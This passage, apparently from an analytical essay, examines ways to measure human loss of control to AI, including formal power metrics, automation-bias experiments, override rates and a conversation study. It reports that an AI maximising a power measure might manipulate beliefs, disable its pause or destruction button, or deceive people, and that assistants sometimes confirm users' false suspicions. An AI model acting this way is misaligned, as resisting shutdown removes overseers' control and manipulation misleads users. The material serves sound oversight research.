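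The definition of a sovereignty node is even more sensitive to how actors are divided. If the government splits the ministry into two equal departments, each has a control mass of 250 and the AI system's 400 becomes the largest, even though nobody has gained or lost power over any decision. A modeller could produce the opposite result by counting each copy of the AI system separately, which is the problem of layers again.

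Shu and Wei anticipate the objection that "energy" is a metaphor and not a measurable quantity, and call it "a fair caution". They reply that they don't mean a physical quantity, and that the concept is useful because it combines rate, impact and reach. They point out that economists use concepts such as market power and transaction costs that have no physical basis.

The reply addresses the word "energy" but not the difficulty of measuring it. Market power is a useful idea largely because economists can estimate it from prices and costs. Shu and Wei acknowledge that their propositions still need calibration in particular sectors, and suggest case studies in finance, military command support, critical infrastructure and software operations. Until someone does that work, the formula is mainly a sensible list of what to record.

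### A dictator with obedient AI and a state with no leader

Power can become concentrated among people, or it can pass from people to AI. If a dictator's police, courts and tax office were AI systems that followed every order, ordinary citizens would have no say, but a person would still be in control. If 100 AI systems each ran a hundredth of the government and no person could change what any of them did, citizens would also have no say, and no person would be in control.

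*Human empowerment in an AI society* counts people forcing their will on others as disempowerment, along with humanity losing its ability to steer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the two as different routes to disaster, because a misused AI system may be working as intended.

A single concentration index handles this badly. The table assumes that everyone within each group has an equal share of decision power.

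| Society | AI's share of power | Herfindahl index, everyone | Herfindahl index, people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dictator with obedient AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten people share half, 100 AI systems share half | 50% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100 AI systems, no people | 100% | 0.01 | Undefined |

The index for everyone is lowest, and so apparently best, in the country where people have lost all their power. AI's share of power correctly shows that country as the worst, but it gives the dictatorship a perfect score. A risk model would therefore need to report both AI's share and the concentration of power among people. Merging them into one number would require someone to decide how bad a dictator is compared with an automated state. People could reasonably disagree about whether a cruel dictator who will eventually die is worse than a generous automated state that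 may last indefinitely. Neither figure measures how much power each citizen has over their own life.

AI can also help create a dictatorship without gaining any power itself. A ruler normally needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. In practice, the smallest group that can govern, or minimal coalition, includes many of them. If obedient machines replace them, the coalition may shrink to one person while AI's share of power remains zero. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, this is human disenfranchisement. The size of the minimal coalition would show it if the modeller had counted the soldiers and clerks to begin with, but a modeller who relied on a constitution could miss them because it probably wouldn't list them.

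The two kinds of loss can also occur together, because general orders leave many decisions to the AI systems that carry them out. If the dictator tells the systems to keep order, they have to choose whom to arrest. They might make 100,000 arrests a year, and the dictator could reverse any of them but might hear about only 100. For the other 99,900, AI's share of power is much closer to 100% than to zero, even though the systems have never disobeyed an order.

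## Measuring people's power to reach their goals

Ordinary citizens have as little power under a dictator with obedient AI as in a state that AI systems run by themselves. The fifth proposal is to measure this power directly, by working out how able people are to achieve the things they might want, and to report any fall as the loss of control.

The argument for measuring people's power is that the other measures only record symptoms of losing it. Unreviewed decisions, functions that nobody can take back and concentrated votes often accompany a loss of power, but they can also occur without one. A spam filter makes millions of unreviewed decisions and leaves its users freer to get on with their work. Most towns could no longer light their streets with gas lamps, but this doesn't make anyone there less powerful. People can also lose power when some of the symptoms are absent, as in the prosperous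 country whose ministers hold every vote but can't change anything.

### The difference one actor makes

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), defined A's power over B as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't act. Dahl imagines a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail the student for not reading it, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over whether the student reads the book is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

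Dahl wrote only about power between people, but the formula also works for a minister and an AI system. If a minister's order to change a benefits rule raises the chance of the change from 5% to 90%, the minister's power over that rule is 0.85. If ten years later the same order raises the chance only from 5% to 10%, the power has fallen to 0.05, even though the minister's legal authority is the same.

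The subtraction also helps identify people who only appear to have power. If someone stands on an American street corner and orders drivers to keep to the right, they all will, but they would have done so anyway, so M is zero. An official who signs whatever an AI system recommends is in a similar position if the recommendation would have taken effect without the signature.

Dahl could not find a valid way to combine different powers into a single scale. For example, he could get ten students to attend a Friday exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought no one could say who had more power unless they were willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

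The data are also hard to get. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes, but they had no systematic record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the senators' own votes instead. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, could therefore rank as the most influential. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and Zelig poses the same problem for voting records. Dahl still thought the definition was worth having, because it shows what is wrong with the cruder measures that researchers have to use.

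### Empowerment as information

A risk model needs a measure of what people can do in general, not just what one actor can make another do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed one that applies to any animal, person or robot. They treat an agent's actions as a signal sent into the world, and ask how much of that signal the agent could detect afterwards:

empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor readings)

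I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the later readings give about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. For example, if a person has eight buttons and each reliably turns on a different light, you can tell from the light which button they pressed, so their empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If all eight buttons turn on the same light, or the lights come on at random, their empowerment is zero.

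Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only effects that the agent can perceive. If a patient can make a neuron fire but never perceives any result, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing. Later work on AI usually replaces the agent's sensor readings with states of the world.

Neither version needs a list of what people want. This is convenient, but it creates a serious flaw, because a person can have high empowerment without knowing how to get what they want. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes an AI system that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. If the remote has eight unlabelled buttons with different effects, the person's empowerment is 3 bits, the same as with labels. But if they want one particular result, their first press has only a one-in-eight chance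 of producing it. A ministry that received a control panel with a thousand unexplained settings for its AI systems would also gain a lot of empowerment but little ability to get the results it wants.

### Scoring one person's goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) avoids this by basing its measure on goals. The measure is designed as an objective for AI systems to pursue, but a risk model could also report it.

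The first step is to calculate C, a person's capability to attain a goal, for each goal on a list. C is 1 if the person has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is the average value of C one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. This makes C the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81. The examples below ignore discounting.

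The calculation has to predict what a person would do if they had a given goal, and how other people and the AI system would behave. It doesn't require knowing what the person actually wants.

The second step combines the capabilities into a score for the person, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C²

(This I is a different quantity from the mutual information above.) Suppose someone is deciding whether to move to the city, whether to change jobs, and whether to care for a parent at home. The eight possible combinations of these yes/no choices are the eight goals.

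| Situation | Chance of getting the chosen combination | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The person can bring about any of the eight | 100% | 3 bits |
| The person succeeds half the time | 50% | 1 bit |
| One combination happens whatever the person does | 100% for one, 0% for the rest | 0 bits |
| Pure chance decides | 12.5% | −3 bits |

Three bits correspond to three free yes/no choices. If an unreliable automated housing office and job centre cut the person's chance of success to one half, the sum of squares falls from 8 to 2 and the score falls from 3 bits to 1. The last row also describes someone with eight unlabelled buttons, so this measure gives them −3 bits, while empowerment gives them 3.

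Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms, which are conditions that they think any measure of power should meet.

| Condition | What follows |
|---|---|
| Every goal counts alike, more capability always means more power, a capability that is equal in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher, and unreachable goals add nothing | Transform each C and add up the results |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The transformation curves upwards |
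| Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher | The transformation is C raised to a power above 1 |
| Scores for unrelated parts of life add up | Take the logarithm of the sum |

The axioms for C leave its exact form open, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one. They also chose an exponent of 2, for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, and only an exponent of 2 gives −3 bits to a person when chance alone decides among the eight.

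The second condition is the most debatable. It favors reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts as more power than a choice between two coin tosses. That seems reasonable, but oddly, someone who does better than chance can score lower than someone who has no choice at all. For example, a person who gets the combination they want 30% of the time, when chance alone would give 12.5%, scores about −0.5 bits.

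### Adding up a population

The third step combines the individual scores:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The formula sums over people, and ξ (xi) determines how strongly it penalises inequality. Heitzig and Potham allow any value above zero, and these examples use 1. Two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate of −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, their scores still add up to 6, but the aggregate falls to about 0.9 bits.

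Again, most of this follows from axioms, some of which resemble those for individuals. Of the others, one requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave the total unchanged, and another requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raise it. With ξ at 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. With ξ at 2, even unlimited gains to three others who also started with 1 bit each could not make up for it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

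Unlike the concentration measures, the formula can be used to rate how bad a dictator is compared with an automated state.

| Ten people | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| Everyone has 3 bits | −0.3 bits |
| A dictator has 20 bits and the other nine have none | −3.2 bits |
| Nobody has any | −3.3 bits |

The dictatorship and the automated state come out almost equally bad because the dictator's enormous power counts for almost nothing. People who think a human ruler is much better or much worse than an automated one will reject this answer, but it at least follows from stated assumptions.

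The aggregate also falls as the population grows. Ten people with 3 bits each have a lower aggregate than two such people, and doubling a population without changing anyone's power lowers the aggregate by exactly 1 bit. A risk model would therefore show a baby boom as a large loss of power unless the modeller held the population fixed. Dividing the sum by the number of people would correct this but break the axiom about all-powerful people. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when anyone applies the measure on a very large scale.

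### Bits in an event table

Like the dollar, this measure meets several of the requirements for a risk model's output. It has a unit, it ranks outcomes, and zero has a definite meaning for an individual. The modeller still has to choose the date from which to measure the loss. If a software failure cut all ten people in the first row from 3 bits to 1, the aggregate would fall by 2 bits. The modeller could then list the failure in an event table with a loss of 2 bits and a yearly rate.

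Another rule combines the aggregates of different places, but not by adding them. Two towns with aggregates of 2 bits each have a joint aggregate of 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham note that, under their axioms, scores for unrelated parts of life can't simply be added once there is more than one person.

Losing 2 bits always divides a person's number of effective options by four. Going from 1,024 options to 256 therefore counts the same for an individual as going from eight to two, although most people would presumably mind the second more. The inequality penalty in the aggregate partly corrects for this.

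### Goals, choices and groups

Calculating C is the hard part. It requires a model of how the world works, a list of possible goals, and a model of how people behave. Nobody has a model of the world that could predict a citizen's chance of attaining every goal on a long list. The choice of goals and the model of behavior can also change the result enormously.

Suppose a modeller lists four goals: having a home, having a job, getting an education, and voting out a bad government. If someone can attain all four and then loses the ability to vote out a bad government, their measured power falls by log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. If the modeller instead lists 100 different homes as separate goals, the list has 103 entries, and the same loss lowers measured power by only 0.014 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating every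 possible state of the world as a goal. The result then depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. They also mention weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, which would bring back the problem of choosing weights.

The measure can also overstate people's power when goals overlap. If an AI-run state gives everyone eight good things whatever they do, and each is a separate goal, everyone scores 3 bits despite controlling nothing. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, recommends a list of goals in which every possible course of events fulfils exactly one. The eight combinations of three choices meet that standard, and someone whose combination is fixed then correctly scores zero. The 2026 version requires only that every state fulfil at least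 one goal. Adding the present state as a goal in the earlier example reduces the loss from the unreliable offices from 2 bits to about 1.6.

The model of behaviour matters because people make mistakes, especially when they have many options. This table uses one of Heitzig and Potham's standard assumptions about imperfect choice, with an invented skill level.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Score |
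|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.6 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.1 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.6 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.1 bits |

This person has the most power with six options, and 100 options leave them worse off than no choice would. If they could pick correctly from 100 options 60% of the time, they would score 5.2 bits. Two modellers could therefore agree on everything a government offers its citizens and still differ by 6 bits because they disagree about how well people choose.

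A sum over individuals can also miss power that people have only as a group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency as the practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. One voter barely changes the chance that a government falls, even in a healthy democracy, so by Dahl's measure that voter would lose almost nothing if elections stopped working, even though the voters together would lose a great deal. Heitzig and Potham note that a modeller could score groups on their collective goals, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with population, and ten people already form 1,023.

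### Power that depends on goodwill

Suppose an AI system currently does whatever a country's citizens ask, but the citizens could not make it continue. Heitzig and Potham's formula uses a prediction of what the system will do, so the citizens score highly as long as the system is likely to keep helping.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, instead measures the value a person can guarantee themselves whatever an AI adviser says. In the simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that they value, worth 1, and an easy one worth 0. Suppose they follow the adviser in 30% of rounds and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. A bad adviser could steer them to the easy task in that 30%, so they can guarantee only 0.7 per round, a loss of 0.3. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, they would get 1 per round but could still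 guarantee only 0.7, because they could not resist if the advice changed.

Oberman connects this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On that view, people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it never happens. This view fits the country that depends on a helpful AI system better than Heitzig and Potham's score does. But a strict worst-case measure also treats ordinary trust as a loss, since a patient under anaesthetic can guarantee nothing. Oberman's full index gives credit for help that the adviser actually provides, so the loss with the good adviser returns to zero. A risk model could report the guarantee and the credit separately to show how much of people's apparent power depends on goodwill.

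The guarantee can also shrink without any single piece of advice doing harm. In one of Oberman's numerical examples, an adviser that seeks approval has a reason to build up the user's reliance when sessions last 16 rounds, but not when they last 15. The index uses what people could do alone at the start as its baseline, and leaves out any later decline in their unaided skill. The deskilling that researchers looked for in colonoscopy would therefore have to be measured separately.

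### Estimates outside small simulated worlds

Most calculations of empowerment come from gridworlds, which are simulated boards where agents move from square to square. Two projects have gone beyond gridworlds, but neither estimated how much power people have.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimated empowerment in realistic web-browsing and tool-use tasks, and found that it correlated strongly with task success. Although the agents were AI systems rather than people, the result suggests that a modeller could estimate empowerment from records of what agents do, without a complete model of the world, at least where software logs every action.

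Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to people who write code with an AI assistant. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of a human programmer's code was, then trained the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a test with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a baseline assistant, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This is evidence that people like such an assistant, but it doesn't show how many bits of power they gained, because predictability was only a stand-in for empowerment.

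Heitzig and Potham have left large-scale estimation methods and tests of the approach to a later paper. Meanwhile, someone could estimate C for a single institution by experiment. A benefits office could assign volunteers eight tasks at random, such as correcting a wrong address or overturning a mistaken refusal, and record how often they succeeded. If the success rate on every task fell from 90% to 60% after the office introduced an AI system, C would fall from 2.7 bits to 1.5. The trial would need no model of the world or of human behaviour, because real people would be dealing with the real office. But someone would still have to choose the tasks, and no such trial could test whether citizens were able to replace their government.

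### A measure to report and a target to maximise

Heitzig and Potham analyse what an AI system would do if it tried to increase their measure. Much of this behaviour sounds helpful, such as asking for confirmation before irreversible actions and sharing resources fairly. They also list effects that may be unwelcome. The system might manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let people destroy or even pause it, gain power faster than people do, or redistribute power between people or over time.

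In one of Heitzig and Potham's calculations, people have 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system keeps its pause button working only if the probability that people will press it is below about 1 in 11 at each step. It disables the button that would destroy it unless people are very unlikely to use it. Heitzig and Potham don't think these effects are clearly bad, because they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, but this argument won't reassure anyone who doubts the formula.

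Simulations give another reason for caution. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in a gridworld that also contained a bystander. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts. An assistant that maximised Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would at least have to take the bystander into account.

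None of this rules out reporting the measure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests trying formal measures of power but warns that they may be unsuitable for an AI system to maximise. A measure used for reporting has to be roughly right about situations that arise, but a target also has to be right about the strange situations that a capable system might create because they score well. For example, people rarely come across something like the unlabelled remote control by accident, but a system that maximised empowerment might build one. Heitzig and Potham recommend only partial maximisation, because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. They also suggest using the measure as a constraint, so that a system could pursue other aims only if long-term human power did not fall.

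The distinction answers the worry about the pause button, because a number in a report cannot disable the button. It answers the worry about manipulation less well. Heitzig and Potham expect deception when people would attain more goals by holding false beliefs about one another. The formula would then give the deceived population a higher score, and the deception would appear in a report as a gain in power.

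People can also game a published measure. If regulators fined companies for reducing their customers' power, a company could add dozens of trivial settings to its product and ask for each to count as a goal. An independent body would therefore have to set the list of goals in advance, and probably keep part of it secret.

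## When an AI decision counts as lost control

Before a regulator can publish any measure of lost control, someone has to decide which AI decisions count, and the proposals differ on this. Suppose a claims officer signs 400 AI-drafted refusals a day, spending about a minute on each, while a programmer lets an AI agent write code all afternoon and then tests the result. A log of approvals would record human oversight of all 400 refusals and none of the coding. But the officer may never notice a bad refusal, while the programmer's tests may catch nearly every bad line of code.

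Counting signatures would then miss the loss of control at the benefits office and wrongly show one at the software company. Measuring people's power would in principle classify both cases correctly, but nobody can yet calculate that power for a real institution. To correct the count, a modeller needs to know how often human reviewers catch bad decisions, and whether people who stop approving AI decisions lose influence over the results.

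### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on human review by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

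| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists caught only about 46% of the false suggestions. But the AI product was fictional, and the researchers chose which suggestions to falsify. A real tool would make different mistakes, some easier to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

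More recent experiments have found smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 physicians who had trained in using AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. Their diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% when the model's advice had no errors and 73.3% when it had some.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI estimate. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

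The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 harmful switches as a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. A catch rate needs a smaller denominator, the number of times the AI contradicted a correct first judgement. If that happened 100 times, the experts gave way in 38% of those cases. If it happened 300 times, they gave way in 13%.

People can err by following an AI's wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias, measured as following wrong advice, at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. The experiment did not cover problems that a system fails to flag, such as urgent claims that a benefits office's software never marks as urgent.

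Motivation may explain much of the variation in automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and reason to hurry. The four that found no evidence all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to fix a wrong one when doing so took extra work.

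These findings are only partly reassuring about the benefits office. Its officers are trained, and training seems to help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small breast-imaging simulation with 20 resident doctors, more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also experts doing a familiar task. And an officer who can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to overturn it has much the same incentives as a crowd worker.

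Evidence from ordinary work is rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying. But this doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment, because a doctor who agrees with correct advice writes the same notes as one who never saw it.

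The failure rates in these experiments range from 4% to 80%, and they have different denominators. This literature contains no catch rate for benefits officers, so an office would have to measure its own.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The cheapest test is the override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers change. Most logs already contain it, and Boudreaux's list of trends to watch includes it. But it mixes three quantities:

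override rate = p × e + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of the AI system's decisions that are wrong, e is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn. Three invented benefits offices show the problem.

| Office | Refusals that are wrong (p) | Wrong refusals caught (e) | Correct refusals overturned (f) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
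| B | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

All three offices would report the same override rate, even though office A's reviewers stop every bad refusal, office B's miss four out of five, and office C's do no better than picking files at random. A trend in the rate is no easier to interpret. If it fell from 5% to 1% over three years, the system might have improved or the reviewers might have stopped reading the files.

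An office could separate the three quantities by asking independent experts to decide a random sample of claims again. That works well for p but poorly for e when errors are rare. If 2% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 500 refusals contains about ten wrong ones, too few to usefully estimate how many the reviewers catch.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Planting errors makes it possible to test whether people catch them even when real errors are rare. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener reacts. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests the same test for people who oversee AI, to reveal who is "rubber-stamping" its decisions.

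A benefits office could write 100 bad refusals, such as one that counts a claimant's income twice, and mix them into the real files over several weeks. Before any letters went out, it would withdraw the bad refusals that reviewers missed. If the reviewers caught 50, the estimated catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. If the office planted only 20 and the reviewers caught 10, the interval would be 27% to 73%.

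The result can greatly change the weighted share of decisions without oversight. In the earlier example of content removals and benefit denials, the share was 37% if every review worked and 67% if officers caught only half of the bad denials. The denials that officers review carry 60% of the total weight, so each ten-point drop in their catch rate adds six points to the share.

| Catch rate for bad benefit denials | Weighted share without oversight |
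|---|---|
| 100% | 37% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 0% | 97% |

A count of signatures would give 37% in every row. The test with 100 planted refusals would narrow the estimate to between 61% and 73%, which is precise enough to be useful. The catch rate for content removals hardly matters because people review so few of them. If those reviewers also missed half of the bad removals, the share would rise by less than two points.

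The test can still make an institution look better than it is. A comment on *A few quick thoughts* points out that testers will tend to plant failures that they expect and can easily write. An AI system's most dangerous mistakes may be ones the testers would also miss. The comment adds that oversight often fails after someone has spotted the problem, because the institution fears liability or responds slowly. The office should therefore track each planted refusal until someone cancels it, not just until a reviewer flags it.

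Planted errors also make errors more common and remind reviewers to look for them. That probably improves the work, but it may also make the measured catch rate higher than the rate in offices that never run the test.

### How much of an outcome only the human explains

A catch rate doesn't show how much difference the reviewer makes overall. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of that:

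responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. Z is the final outcome, and Y is everything the automated system did. The measure is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the system's actions are known. If an officer signs every recommendation, the recommendation predicts the outcome perfectly and the officer's responsibility is zero.

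Here are some values for an AI system that recommends refusing half of all claims and is equally likely to be wrong either way.

| Reviewer | System's error rate | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | Any | 0% |
| Corrects every error | 1% | 8% |
| Corrects every error | 10% | 47% |
| Overturns 10% of decisions at random | Any | 47% |
| Ignores the system and tosses a coin | Any | 100% |

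The measure captures how much the reviewer affects the outcome, for better or worse, so a perfect reviewer of a very good system scores only 8%, while a reviewer who tosses a coin scores 100%. The catch rate is the better input for the weighted share.

The model is more useful for explaining why people defer. Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and whose operator can always overrule it. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the system is and has some information of their own. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at classifying objects, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, responsibility is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the operator's responsibility is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor.

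A low override rate may therefore be a sensible response to a better-informed system. It also means an organization can fully comply with a law requiring a human signature even though the human has almost no effect on the decision. Douer and Meyer call broad human-in-the-loop policies "misleading" for this reason, and warn that the person who signs may take the blame for outcomes they barely influenced.

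The exception is when the operator and the system disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. With a system three times as good as the operator, the operator's responsibility was under 10% when both weighed mistakes the same way, but 40–50% when they weighed them very differently. An officer who thinks wrongly refusing a claim is far worse than wrongly paying one should overrule a system that treats the two alike, however accurate it is. If such officers almost never overrule it, that is better evidence of lost control than a low override rate alone.

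Asking reviewers how much they contribute to a decision is a poor substitute for measuring their contribution. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found in experiments that people's sense of responsibility for decisions they made with automated help did not depend mainly on their actual contribution.

### AI use that gives people more power

A decision made by AI without human approval is not necessarily a loss of control. *A few quick thoughts* argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many people would see it as AI doing valuable work for them. AI adoption figures don't distinguish this case from one in which people have lost control.

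*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other is necessarily worse off, but a gain in the power to do things need not make anyone worse off. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and influential while patients gain years in which to pursue their own plans. Similarly, an AI system that becomes able to do more may increase or reduce what people can do.

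The share of decisions AI handles doesn't show whether people still control those decisions. This is a problem for *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard that presents indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society as a way to monitor gradual disempowerment. Suppose AI handles 80% of benefit claims in each of two towns. In one, the council changes an eligibility rule and the system applies it the next morning, whereas retraining the staff used to take six months. In the other, the council has ordered the same change three times and the supplier still hasn't made it. The dashboard would show 80% for both, although the first council has gained power and the second has lost it.

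The adoption figure is still worth publishing, because a town that doesn't use AI can't lose control to it. But it measures exposure to loss of control, as the number of houses on a flood plain measures exposure to flooding. To measure loss, the dashboard would need a second figure, such as how long the council takes to change what the system does. *A few quick thoughts* suggests also interviewing the people who use the AI and asking whether they can predict what it will do. On this view, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who picks the best of whatever an image generator produces.

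People can stop approving each of an AI's decisions and still monitor what it does. Anthropic found that experienced users of its programming agent approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same figures under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These rates are also per turn, so if an experienced user's agent took three times as many actions in each turn, that user would interrupt less often per action. Even so, the finding shows that a missing approval is weak evidence of lost control. Planting bugs in the agent's code would show whether users catch as much as they did when they approved every step.

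### Disempowered users in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, examines how AI use affects people rather than how widely AI is adopted. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI assistant could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

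Under this definition, using AI can be empowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation isn't disempowered, according to the study. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Deferring to an expert also doesn't count in itself.

Researchers usually can't see a person's real values in a chat transcript, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. It covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary reports the results as frequencies.

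| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in software development. In the most common pattern of potential belief distortion, users sought confirmation of something they already suspected, and the assistant gave it.

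These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". *Who's in Charge?* also warns against treating its rates as precise.

The study also found signs of actual harm. Users had apparently acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so. Some users had sent romantic or family messages that the assistant wrote and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Any record would show that a person chose to send each message, so human approval can hide lost control in private life too.

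The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in what people discuss can't be the whole explanation. The study doesn't attribute the rise to any one cause. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant.

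Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. They were above average when users had come to believe something false and acted on it, presumably because those users still believed it. User ratings are therefore a bad indicator of whether people have kept control.

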